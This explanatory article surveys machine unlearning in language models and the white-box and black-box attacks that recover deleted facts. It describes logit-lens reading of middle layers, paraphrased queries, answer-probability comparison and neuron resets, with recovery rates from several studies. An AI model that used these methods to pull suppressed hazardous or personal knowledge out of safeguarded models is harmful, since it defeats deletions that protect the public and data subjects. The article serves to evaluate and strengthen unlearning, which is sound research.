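# White-box and black-box recovery of deleted facts from language models

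## Deleted facts and levels of access

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer gives out specific information, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it when a model has learned personal data, copyrighted text, or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though whether that right extends to trained models is still debated, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

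Deleting a fact from a language model does little good if an attacker can recover it, so researchers test deletions by attacking the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and can run them, read the intermediate results and change them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An attack's recovery rate is the share of deleted facts it recovers. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was the first study to test both kinds of attack on the same deleted facts. Published recovery rates vary widely, partly because studies define deletion, access and recovery differently.

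### From a training sentence to an answer

Suppose a few web pages in a model's training data say that Leonor Vasquim, an invented person, was born in Lisbon. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. With enough repetition, "Lisbon" becomes the most likely continuation of "Leonor Vasquim was born in". The model stores the fact only as many small adjustments to weights that also help store other facts, not as a row in a table.

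When a user types the opening of that sentence, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that one layer hands to the next is the hidden state. Two components in each layer add to it: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block known as the MLP, which works on each token separately. Leaving out minor terms, the hidden state x after layer n is

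x(n) = x(n−1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced where a fact enters this process. They took about 1,200 queries that each of two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, answered correctly, and blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answers depended on. In the early layers, the MLPs add information associated with the person at the last token of the name. The relation ("was born in") then reaches the final position, and attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the matching attribute. When the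 researchers stopped the final position from reading the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. They also applied the model's last scoring step to hidden states from the middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. Close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at the name's position were words tied to the subject, such as "quarterback" and "NFL" for Joe Montana. Vasquim's birthplace could therefore be readable inside a model well before it reaches the output, and might remain readable there after a change that blocks only the output.

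A model may also be able to retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched two 8-billion-parameter models for the smallest set of layers that still produced the right answer. For most facts they found at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer, that also sufficed. The location also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places the main store in the early MLPs of GPT-type models and in the attention components of Qwen-type ones. An edit meant to delete the Lisbon fact therefore has to cover several layers and any alternative sets, and the components to edit depend on the model.

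### Four ways to stop the answer

Developers most often use refusal training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests. When asked where Vasquim was born, for example, the model replies, "I can't help with that". *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the primary safeguard against harmful queries and notes that adversarial prompts can get around it. Patil and colleagues also worry that a model trained to withhold an answer may still contain it.

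Model editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights to change its answer about one fact. Researchers devised it to correct a model's factual errors, and Patil and colleagues adapted it to deletion. After a successful edit, the model no longer answers "Lisbon" when prompted for Vasquim's birthplace, but its answers about her profession and other people's birthplaces stay the same.

Unlearning methods usually work on larger targets. The developer supplies a forget set, the facts or texts to remove, and trains the model further. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) set the demanding goal that the changed system should neither show nor retain what the forget set contains, and should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the forget set a lower probability. Li and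 colleagues' method, CUT, works on hidden states instead. One part of its training objective pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards those of a model that is a novice in the subject, and a second part discourages changes to the hidden states for ordinary text.

Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the offending data the gold standard. It is also the most expensive option, since one training run for a very large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Exact unlearning procedures require less retraining and keep the same guarantee, but Bogen and colleagues note that a developer must plan for them before the original training begins.

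Only retraining starts from weights that were never trained on the sentence about Vasquim. Other methods may only suppress the fact, which stops the model from giving it but leaves it in the weights, whereas removal leaves nothing there to recover. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for taking the influence of particular training data out of the model, and they class editing, further training and output filters as suppression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add a middle level, where the internal trace is weaker but still present. They use "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and they found no method in their survey that achieves this.

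Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, assume that no method could recover a fact that a model had really unlearned, so a successful recovery is a sign that the fact was only suppressed. A failed recovery doesn't show that the fact is gone, because the attack may just be weak. A model can also give a correct answer without recovering a deleted fact. For example, a retrained model that has never seen the name Vasquim might still guess Lisbon because the name looks Portuguese. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a model can use what it has learned about other phone numbers to produce one that its developer removed from the training data.

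### What an attacker can reach

There are several levels of partial access between seeing only a model's text and having its full weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classify these levels for outside testers of AI companies' models, but they also apply to attackers.

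| Level | What the attacker has | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Inputs and the model's written replies | Rephrased questions, jailbreaks, automated search for prompts |
| Output probabilities | Scores for some or all possible next tokens | A view of answers that rank high but never appear in the text |
| Fine-tuning service | The provider trains the model on the attacker's examples and hosts the result | Relearning: further training that brings deleted knowledge back |
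| Internal activations | Hidden states for chosen inputs | The logit lens, and small classifiers trained on hidden states |
| Full weights | The whole model, on the attacker's own machine | Gradients to steer the search for prompts, and any change to the weights |
| Two versions | The model before and after deletion | A comparison that points to what the deletion changed |

Someone with a model's weights can run it privately and query it, and so can do everything a black-box attacker can. Casper and colleagues list which techniques each level of access allows, and every technique that needs only queries is also open to someone with the weights. The best attack available to someone with the weights therefore recovers at least as much from a given model as the best attack available to someone who can only query it. A particular white-box attack can still recover less than a particular black-box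 one, since a well-designed series of questions can work better than a poor use of the weights. Published white-box recovery rates each cover only one method or a few.

The order of the middle levels is less fixed, since a company may sell fine-tuning but withhold output probabilities. The names for the levels are even less consistent. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues list it as possible only with white-box access or something close to it. Shankar and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who also knows the model's architecture, or knows that the developer ran an unlearning procedure. The meaning of "black-box" varies too. Patil and colleagues give their black-box attacker only sampled text, but *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes the output probabilities.

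The attacks in the bottom row of the table require a copy of the model from before the deletion. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* excludes them on the grounds that a company complying with a deletion rule will normally overwrite the old model at once. That is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but much less so for one that the public has already downloaded. Comparing versions doesn't always require their weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how to find out what fine-tuning changed by using the two versions' next-token probabilities, which some hosting services return. If a service returns only the top five tokens, the two lists may overlap too little to compare.

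### Counting what comes back

Patil and colleagues allow an attack a fixed number of guesses, the candidate budget B, and count it as successful if the right answer is among them. The recovery rate is the share of facts the attack recovers. They give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. An attacker may be able to check guesses one at a time, as with passwords. An attacker may also act on all of them at once, for example by harassing someone at every candidate email address. Finally, a person who has asked for her work address to be deleted would hardly be satisfied if it reliably appeared in a short list. A larger budget can only raise the rate, so the rate at B = 20 is a poor guide to the same attack's success with a single guess.

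Studies of hazardous knowledge mostly count correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their standard test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built from questions that lie close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, or 3,668 in all, fewer than the 4,157 in Li and colleagues' 2024 paper. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest score. A model that knows nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Picking the right letter is easier than writing out the answer, so a recovered score on WMDP does not by itself show that the model can write out the answer.

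WMDP tests knowledge that models picked up in their original training, from documents nobody can fully list. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), uses invented facts instead. It consists of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each, which GPT-4 generated from attributes such as birthplace and parents' professions. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts appear nowhere else, they can also train a second model on only the remaining authors, as a reference that never learned the deleted facts. Maini and colleagues compare how strongly each model prefers a paraphrase of the true answer to a set of false ones. If deletion has worked, the unlearned model and the reference should be hard to tell apart.

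Free-text answers need a different rule. A second language model can act as judge and score how much of the deleted information a reply leaks. Diamant and colleagues mention an early benchmark on the Harry Potter books that used GPT-4 in this way. The resulting rate depends on the judge's instructions and on how much leakage counts as a success. For copyrighted works, the usual measure is how much of the original the model reproduces word for word. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built a benchmark of this kind from songs and books. A model could pass it and still retell a book's whole plot. That may satisfy a publisher, but it would not help Vasquim, whose birthplace the model could still reveal in other words.

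Scores on the same test are still hard to compare across models, because the models start from different heights and deletion lowers them by different amounts. Normalised recovery corrects for this:

normalised recovery = (attacked accuracy − unlearned accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

If a model scored 65% originally, 30% after unlearning and 51% under attack, the attack recovered (51 − 30) ÷ (65 − 30) = 0.6, or 60% of the lost accuracy. Zero means the attack gained nothing, and one means the score returned to its original level. Diamant and colleagues report all three accuracies. The measure leaves out whatever the unlearned model still answers correctly without an attack, and it becomes erratic when unlearning barely lowers the score. If the score falls only from 65% to 60%, an attack that gains three points also scores 0.6.

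## The first test of both attackers on the same deleted facts

Patil and colleagues deleted facts from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to recover them. With 20 guesses per fact, they recovered 38% of the facts by reading the model's hidden states and 29% by asking rephrased questions. Both figures come from a single combination of editing method, training objective and dataset. In the other combinations they tried on GPT-J, the better of their two white-box attacks recovered between 2% and nearly 100% of the facts. In a few cases, the rephrased questions recovered more than either white-box attack.

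### Deleting one fact at a time

The facts came from two public collections. CounterFact contains sentence openings with factual completions, and zsRE contains short questions and answers derived from Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts with a one-token answer, so that checking a guess meant comparing two tokens. They also dropped every fact for which the model didn't give the correct answer before deletion, since there would be nothing to delete. GPT-J answered correctly for 34% of the one-token facts in CounterFact and 25% of those in zsRE. The final samples were 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

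They deleted each fact separately with one of two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one weight matrix, the second of the two in the MLP of a single layer. In GPT-J this is layer 6 of 28. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that receives a pattern standing for a subject and returns information about it. The edit adds a correction to the matrix W:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

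The row vᵀ responds strongly to the pattern for one subject and weakly to others, and the column u is what the layer then adds to its output. A matrix built from one column and one row has rank one, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. MEMIT was designed to change many facts at once. When it changes only one, it differs from ROME by spreading the correction over several layers, here 5 to 7.

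The editing method determines which weights may change. A separate training objective determines what the change should achieve, and Patil and colleagues compared three existing ones:

- Empty Response makes a fixed reply more likely, either "I don't know" or the meaningless word "dummy".
- Fact Erasure makes the true answer less likely.
- Error Injection makes a chosen false answer more likely. Nobody would want this in a deployed model, and the researchers included it only for comparison.

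The researchers checked every edit before attacking it, and by the usual standards of model editing the deletions had worked. For objectives that lower the probability p of the true answer, the Rewrite Score is 1 − p(after) ÷ p(before), so a score of 100% means the edit reduced that probability to zero. For the other objectives, it measures how far the edit raised the probability of the new reply towards 1. With ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the scores ran from 81% to almost 100%. The researchers also measured how much accuracy the model lost on random other facts and on neighbouring facts, which share the deleted fact's relation and answer. ROME edits on CounterFact lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on random facts, but by 4 to 10 points on neighbouring ones.

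### Reading the answer from the middle layers

An objective like Fact Erasure looks only at the model's final output. If "Spain" is the deleted answer, the edit succeeds as soon as "Spain" is improbable after layer 28, whatever happens at layer 19. Patil and colleagues therefore guessed that the answer might still surface partway through. They looked for it with the logit lens, which in symbols is, for the hidden state h after layer ℓ:

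D(ℓ) = softmax(U h(ℓ))

U is the model's output matrix, and D(ℓ) is the set of next-token probabilities the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ. In the paper's example, the prompt is "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in". After the edit, "Spain" still ranked near the top in some middle layers, then dropped far down the ranking before the final layer.

Head Projection, the simpler of their two white-box attacks, guesses the k most probable tokens from each of several layers, so its budget B is k times the number of layers. The researchers tried different ways of dividing up 20 guesses on a separate set of 100 facts. For GPT-J, the best was the top 4 tokens from each of 5 layers, 17 to 21. Neighbouring layers often have the same top tokens, so the attack may make fewer than 20 different guesses.

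Head Projection can waste guesses on common words that rank high at every layer it reads. Suppose somebody has deleted Leonor Vasquim's birthplace, and "the" and "a" rank high at every layer from 16 onwards, while the probability of "Lisbon" jumps from 1% to 15% between layers 16 and 17 and later fades. The second attack, Probability Delta, ranks words by how much their probability changes between consecutive layers, D(ℓ+1) − D(ℓ). "The" and "a" barely change, so they drop down the list, and "Lisbon" ranks high at the step where it rises. An attacker can collect the biggest rises, the biggest falls or both. On GPT-J, taking the 2 biggest rises at each of 10 layers worked best, which again gives 20 guesses.

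Both white-box attacks only run the model forward, read its hidden states and multiply them by the output matrix. Someone with a copy of the model could also compute gradients, train a classifier on the hidden states or change the weights, but neither attack does any of these.

### Asking again in other words

The black-box attack rephrases the question, because an edit made for one wording usually, but not always, carries over to others. Patil and colleagues had a paraphrasing model rewrite the original prompt and sampled several replies from the edited model for each version. Their best split of the budget was 4 paraphrases with 5 replies each. In the example, the edited model no longer completed "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain", but it did when the sentence ended "is located in the country of". The attack needs only sampled text, which OpenAI's public interface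 already offered at the time.

The way the paraphrases were produced favours the attacker. The researchers gave the paraphrasing model the complete sentence, including the true answer, kept the versions that ended in the answer, and cut off that last word. Someone trying to find out the answer can't do this. With "Spain" in its input, the model may also produce wording that narrows the question, such as "in the country of". But a determined attacker could write such prompts by hand and try more of them, so it's unclear whether the published rate is too high or too low for a real attacker. The procedure does fit someone checking whether her own data is gone, since she already knows the answer.

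### How much came back

For N deleted facts with true answers y₁ to y_N, and a set of guesses Cᵢ for each, the recovery rate is

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the true answer is among the guesses and 0 otherwise. The right value of B depends on how many guesses an attacker could try. A login page may lock after a few wrong passwords, while a harasser can write to 20 email addresses in an afternoon. In the headline setting, Probability Delta recovered 18% of the facts with one guess and 38% with 20. Its recovery rate then levelled off, as did the rates of the other two attacks, so even somewhat longer lists of guesses would miss most of the remaining facts.

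The headline setting uses ROME to delete CounterFact facts from GPT-J, with the Empty Response objective and "dummy" as the reply. The choice of reply makes a large difference. With "I don't know", which is closer to what a developer would want, Probability Delta recovered 56% of the deleted facts and the paraphrase attack recovered 33%.

The table gives all 24 settings that Patil and colleagues report for GPT-J with the two main editing methods. Each cell shows the recovery rate in percent at B = 20, first for the better white-box attack and then for the paraphrase attack. Bold marks the settings where paraphrasing recovered more than either white-box attack. The last three objectives are defences that the researchers designed.

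| Objective | CounterFact, ROME | CounterFact, MEMIT | zsRE, ROME | zsRE, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 25 / 23 | 46 / 34 | 44 / 16 | 43 / 22 |
| Empty Response | 38 / 29 | 73 / 49 | 59 / 13 | 89 / 29 |
| Error Injection | 100 / 20 | 99 / 36 | 45 / 10 | 90 / 33 |
| Head Projection defence | **20 / 28** | **38 / 43** | 57 / 19 | 72 / 28 |
| Max-Entropy defence | **2 / 28** | **39 / 51** | **3 / 19** | 40 / 30 |
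| Input Rephrasing defence | 61 / 29 | 62 / 42 | 85 / 29 | 58 / 28 |

The white-box rates vary far more than the paraphrase rates, which all lie between 10% and 51%. The gaps are widest under Error Injection. On CounterFact, ROME edits of this kind made the model give a false answer, but the true answer was among the white-box attack's 20 guesses for nearly every fact. The researchers stress the result for MEMIT with Empty Response on zsRE because it combines a popular editing method with the standard way of getting a model to withhold information. In that test, the white-box attack recovered 89% of the facts from hidden states, and the paraphrase attack recovered 29%.

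MEMIT edits usually leaked more than ROME edits. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading a change over several layers might make it easier to attack, but they allow that MEMIT may have made weaker edits. The rest of their measurements fit the second explanation quite well. MEMIT did less damage to neighbouring facts in every CounterFact setting and had a lower Rewrite Score than ROME in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

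An appendix to the study effectively contains a baseline, though the researchers don't present it as one. They tried a third editing method, constrained fine-tuning, which had almost no effect with two of the objectives (Rewrite Scores of 0.17% and 0%). The attacks on those models were in effect attacks on the original GPT-J. The white-box attacks recovered 97% to 99% of the CounterFact facts and the paraphrase attack recovered 76%, so the paraphrase attack misses about a quarter of the facts even when nobody has deleted them.

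After the ROME edit, Probability Delta recovered 38% of the facts, which is 39% of what it recovers from the practically untouched model. The paraphrase attack recovered 29%, which is 38% of what it recovers from that same model. The edit therefore reduced both attacks' recovery by about the same proportion. So in this setting, the white-box attack's 9-point lead seems to come more from its being better at finding facts in general than from anything the edit left behind in the hidden states.

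### When questions recovered more than the weights

Patil and colleagues then tried to remove the traces from the middle layers as well. The Head Projection defence adds a penalty whenever the deleted answer comes too close to the top k tokens at any of a chosen set of layers. At each layer the penalty is

max(0, D(answer) − D(k-th token) + m)

where m is a safety margin. The Max-Entropy defence pushes the probabilities at each of those layers towards being equal, so that no token stands out and the logit lens has nothing to pick up.

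With ROME on CounterFact, the Max-Entropy defence worked very well against the attacks that read hidden states. Head Projection recovered 1.7% of the facts and Probability Delta 2.4%, or 14 out of 587. Patil and colleagues describe this as a drop from 38% to 2.4%, using Empty Response as the baseline. The drop is from 25% if the baseline is Fact Erasure, the strongest of the older objectives. The paraphrase attack still recovered 28%, or 164 facts, almost exactly as many as before the defence.

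The same reversal occurs in 5 of the 24 settings, each time under one of the two defences aimed at the logit lens. But someone with the weights can also ignore the hidden states and ask the same questions, and so can recover at least 28% of the facts after the Max-Entropy edit with 20 guesses per fact. The 2.4% success rate is for one attack, and measures only how well the defence hides an answer from the logit lens. A developer who took it for the risk from someone with the weights would underestimate that risk by a factor of at least eleven.

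The 2.4% figure probably understates the success even of logit-lens attacks. The researchers applied the defence to the layers their attacks read and all the layers after those. They list a single set of attack layers per model, which suggests that they didn't choose new ones once the defence was in place. A real attacker would look elsewhere in the model. Results for the Head Projection defence suggest how much a small change in the attack can matter. On CounterFact with ROME, the defence cut the attack it was built to stop to 4%, but Probability Delta, which reads the same kind of data slightly differently, still recovered 20%. The Max-Entropy defence also did much worse with MEMIT, where the better white-box attack still recovered about 40% on both datasets. In the preprint of their study, Patil and colleagues compare deletion to other security problems in which defenders may always be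 "playing catch-up" with new attacks.

Which attack recovers more facts also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the CounterFact test on Llama-2-7B, the most recent of their three models. Paraphrasing beat both white-box attacks in 4 of the 6 settings, including two with no defence aimed at hidden states. With the Max-Entropy defence, the white-box attacks recovered less than 5% of the facts and the paraphrase attack recovered 53%. However, ROME suited this model poorly, and most of the edits lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 16 points. On GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, paraphrasing was not the most successful attack in any of the 16 settings. After most ROME edits it recovered only 3% to 6% of the facts, while Probability Delta recovered 41% even under the Max-Entropy defence.

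All three researchers later took part in a similar test on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) deleted the model's answers to 500 questions about pictures and again allowed 20 guesses per answer. Their strongest black-box attack changed the picture and the question together, and it beat all four of their white-box attacks under 5 of 6 objectives. After plain Fact Erasure, it recovered 45.5% of the answers. The white-box Head Projection attack recovered 30%, or 41% when the attackers first briefly fine-tuned the edited model on unrelated data. The increase shows how much an attacker may gain by changing the weights as well as reading them, which the 2023 study did not test.

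The summary of the later study also depends on the choice of attack. The reported drop in white-box success from 30% to 3.6% under the Head Projection defence is for the attack that the defence was designed to stop. Probability Delta still recovered 13% of the deleted facts from the defended model, and the combined image and question attack recovered 16%.

### Why training on paraphrases failed

In tests by Patil and colleagues, deleting a fact under several wordings made it easier to recover than deleting it under one. The Input Rephrasing defence, meant to stop attackers who reword the question, applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and 5 paraphrases at the same time. In all four combinations of dataset and editing method, the paraphrase attack recovered 6 to 13 points more after this defence than after plain Fact Erasure. The white-box attacks also recovered more, and on zsRE with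 ROME their best rate rose from 44% to 85%.

The defence worked when the attacker used the exact paraphrases from the edit but failed if the wording differed at all. The edit apparently blocked only particular sentences, and a new sentence reached the fact by a route that none of the training sentences had covered.

A second cause may be that one small correction to the weights now had to serve six prompts, which made it less effective even on the original one. Rewrite Scores were lower than for plain Fact Erasure in all four combinations, and on zsRE with ROME the score fell from 95% to 81%. Stronger edits made the paraphrase attack less successful, but they reduced accuracy by almost 5 points on random facts and 28 points on neighbouring ones. The results for constrained fine-tuning make for a fairer comparison, because both versions did the same heavy damage there, about 27 points on neighbours.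 The paraphrase attack recovered 29% after plain Fact Erasure and 13% after the version trained on paraphrases. Training on paraphrases can therefore help, but in the 2023 experiments it did so only when the edit was strong enough to badly reduce the model's accuracy on related subjects.

Training on simple rewordings worked better in the later study of images and text, where the edits were small fine-tuning updates to one layer. It cut the success rate of hard rewordings from 39% to 24%, and that of the combined image and question attack from 45.5% to 32%, with hardly any extra damage. These rates are still high for information that is supposed to be gone. In the slides for their conference talk, Patil and colleagues treat the black-box defence as part of the more general problem of making a model behave consistently under every rewording, including those an adversary picks. A developer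 defending against the logit lens has a fixed number of layers to cover, whereas there is no limit to the ways an attacker can word a question.

### Public facts, small models and lucky guesses

The three language models in the 2023 study were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and are now several generations old. The facts were the kind found in an encyclopedia. Many web pages mention that Madrid is in Spain, whereas a private address may appear in the training data only a handful of times, and a model might store the two quite differently. The study also simplified the task by using one-token answers. Phone numbers and email addresses take several tokens, and an attacker needs all of them.

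In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tested deletion on real personal data. They found 288 sentences containing email addresses that GPT-J had memorised from its training text, and checked that the model completed each address exactly. They then deleted half of the addresses at a time with several methods and ran variants of the two logit-lens attacks. To score resistance, they took the two rarest tokens of each address, found the one that ranked lower in the attacker's list of 100 candidates, and averaged the ranks. A score of 0 means the tokens are at the top of the list in the most revealing layer, and 100 means they are missing from the list.

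A version of MEMIT raised resistance to the plain logit-lens attack from 0 to 80, and REVS, the study's own editing method, raised it to 81. A score of 80 could mean that a fifth of the addresses are fully exposed and the others safe, or that every address sits far down the list, so it can't be read as "20% recovered". The study does show that the logit lens finds private, rarely repeated strings in GPT-J as easily as public facts, as long as nobody has deleted them.

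The attack based on changes between layers did badly on the same addresses. Resistance to it was 84 before any deletion, when the model would recite every address if prompted, and between 86 and 87 afterwards. An evaluator who ran only this attack on the edited model would have seen a reassuring score, but almost none of it was due to the edit.

The logit lens can fail in a similar way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This isn't a worry on GPT-J, where recovery from the practically unedited model was 97% or more. On another model, a low white-box rate would mean little without the same check.

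Lucky guesses are a more serious problem, because they could inflate the rates. A model that has lost the fact about the Autonomous University of Madrid can still work out the country from the name, just as a model might infer Lisbon from Vasquim's name. Allowing 20 guesses makes this easier, because few countries, languages and professions come up often, and a list of the 20 most common in each category would contain a good share of the right answers.

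Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how often such guessing is right on LAMA, a comparable collection of facts. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question got 22% right with a single guess. The rate was far higher for some types, such as native-language questions, where 60% of the answers were "French". It was close to zero for capitals, where each country has its own answer. A simple statistical classifier that also used the words in the subject's name did well on questions like who makes the Chevrolet Impala.

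Patil and colleagues report no control for this in the main text or the appendices. They could have run the attacks on a model that had never seen the facts, or counted how often the true answer is among the 20 most common answers to each type of question. Selecting facts that GPT-J already answered correctly may have made the problem worse, since some of those correct answers could have been good guesses.

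Guessing can't explain all the results in the table, because the white-box rate on CounterFact with ROME ranges from 2% to almost 100% depending on the objective, even though the facts and the number of guesses are the same down each column. Nor does the 2% measure luck alone, since the Max-Entropy defence flattens all the probabilities in the layers it covers, including those of sensible guesses. The paraphrase rates are harder to interpret. When an edited model answers a reworded question correctly, it may have retrieved the deleted fact or made a plausible guess, and a rate of 28% could include many cases of both. Later tests avoid this ambiguity by using facts that nobody could guess. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, for example, includes randomly generated names with random years of birth.

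## The case for testing against an attacker who holds the weights

Some researchers hold that a fact counts as deleted only if someone who has the weights cannot recover it. In their view, examining the weights can reveal facts that a model still holds but did not output when prompted, since everything it can recall must be somewhere in its weights. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so a remaining fact may still come out under a prompt or a change to the model that nobody has tried yet. This matters most once a developer has published the weights, because later fixes don't reach copies already downloaded.

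*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) considers the unlearning of hazardous knowledge to have failed if there is at least one way to recover a significant part of the lost accuracy. The attacker may leave the weights unchanged, or may train the model further on data that has little or nothing to do with the deleted knowledge. The restriction on data excludes attackers who teach the model the subject again.

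Li and colleagues released the WMDP test in March 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, the data company that helped build it, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. The case for white-box testing is mostly an argument that a low score doesn't justify that conclusion.

### Low scores with the right answer still on top

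The broadest recent evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It used the cybersecurity questions in WMDP to test 23 public versions of open-weight models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. By the usual measure, the unlearning had worked. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up.

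The usual measure looks only at the scores for the letters A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. For a question q and an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₘ, that probability is

P(answer | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | q, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Suppose a harmless question asks which protocol encrypts web traffic, and option C is "TLS". An unlearned model may spread its probability evenly over the four letters and still give "TLS" a higher probability than the other three protocol names. In 14 of the 23 models, the text of the correct answer ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

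An attacker can make this comparison without the weights, using only output probabilities for text he chooses, which some hosted services provide. The count of 14 is therefore stronger evidence against scoring by letter than for testing with the weights. The count also uses a fairly low threshold, since "most" means more than half, and a model that knew nothing would still put the right text first about a quarter of the time, or more often if the wrong options sounded implausible. The attacker must also already have the right answer among his candidates. Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether any of the models could help somebody carry out an attack.

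### Noise in some models, late suppression in others

To find out how the scores had fallen, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron in an MLP computes one number from the hidden state, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The MLP's whole contribution is the sum over its neurons:

MLP(n) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ

Only the activations a, not the vectors w, change with the input. One of the models tested has about 460,000 neurons across all its layers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

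In the models with the best results on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, and stay weak on other text. If a neuron's vector stays the same, what it adds to the hidden state grows in proportion to its activation. These larger contributions outweigh the rest of the sum, so the later layers can no longer compute the answer properly. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger in the input, which in this case is the subject of the text.

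Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR leave a different pattern. NPO and SimNPO treat the forget set as replies to avoid, and TAR is meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. In models unlearned with these four methods, the answer seems to form in the middle layers before the last layers suppress it, much as "Spain" faded before the final layer in GPT-J. 凤凰网 reports that neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger under TAR. The damage therefore spreads to ordinary text as well.

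Shone and Dunlap then tested these explanations by intervening in the models. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

This is better evidence for white-box testing than the count of 14. Models that start at 32% or 47% are below the halfway mark, so if the shares refer to the same set of questions, they are among the nine that an evaluator ranking by probability would have judged clean. An evaluator with only output probabilities would have missed knowledge that someone who could change the hidden states could mostly recover.

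In some models, Shone and Dunlap also reset a few dozen neurons, about one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning. Answers that unlearning had lowered in the model's ranking then ranked first again. Resetting any part of an unlearned model moves it closer to the original, so some of the recovery might come from that alone. To rule this out, they also reset randomly chosen neurons, which had almost no effect.

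Resetting neurons is useful as a diagnostic because it shows that in these models a small, identifiable part of the network was blocking answers that the rest could still produce. It would be pointless as an attack because it requires the weights from both before and after the deletion, and anyone who has the original model can just ask it the question.

The design of WMDP may encourage blocking. A developer trains the model to forget a collection of texts about cyberattacks, then tests it on facts that those texts may not contain. Erasing only the facts in the collection would leave the others in place, and the score would stay high. To lower the score on facts outside the collection, the change has to respond to the subject as a whole, as the overactive neurons do. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap similarly suspect that a method which truly erased information might do badly on today's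 tests, and that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity facts missing from the list of data to delete.

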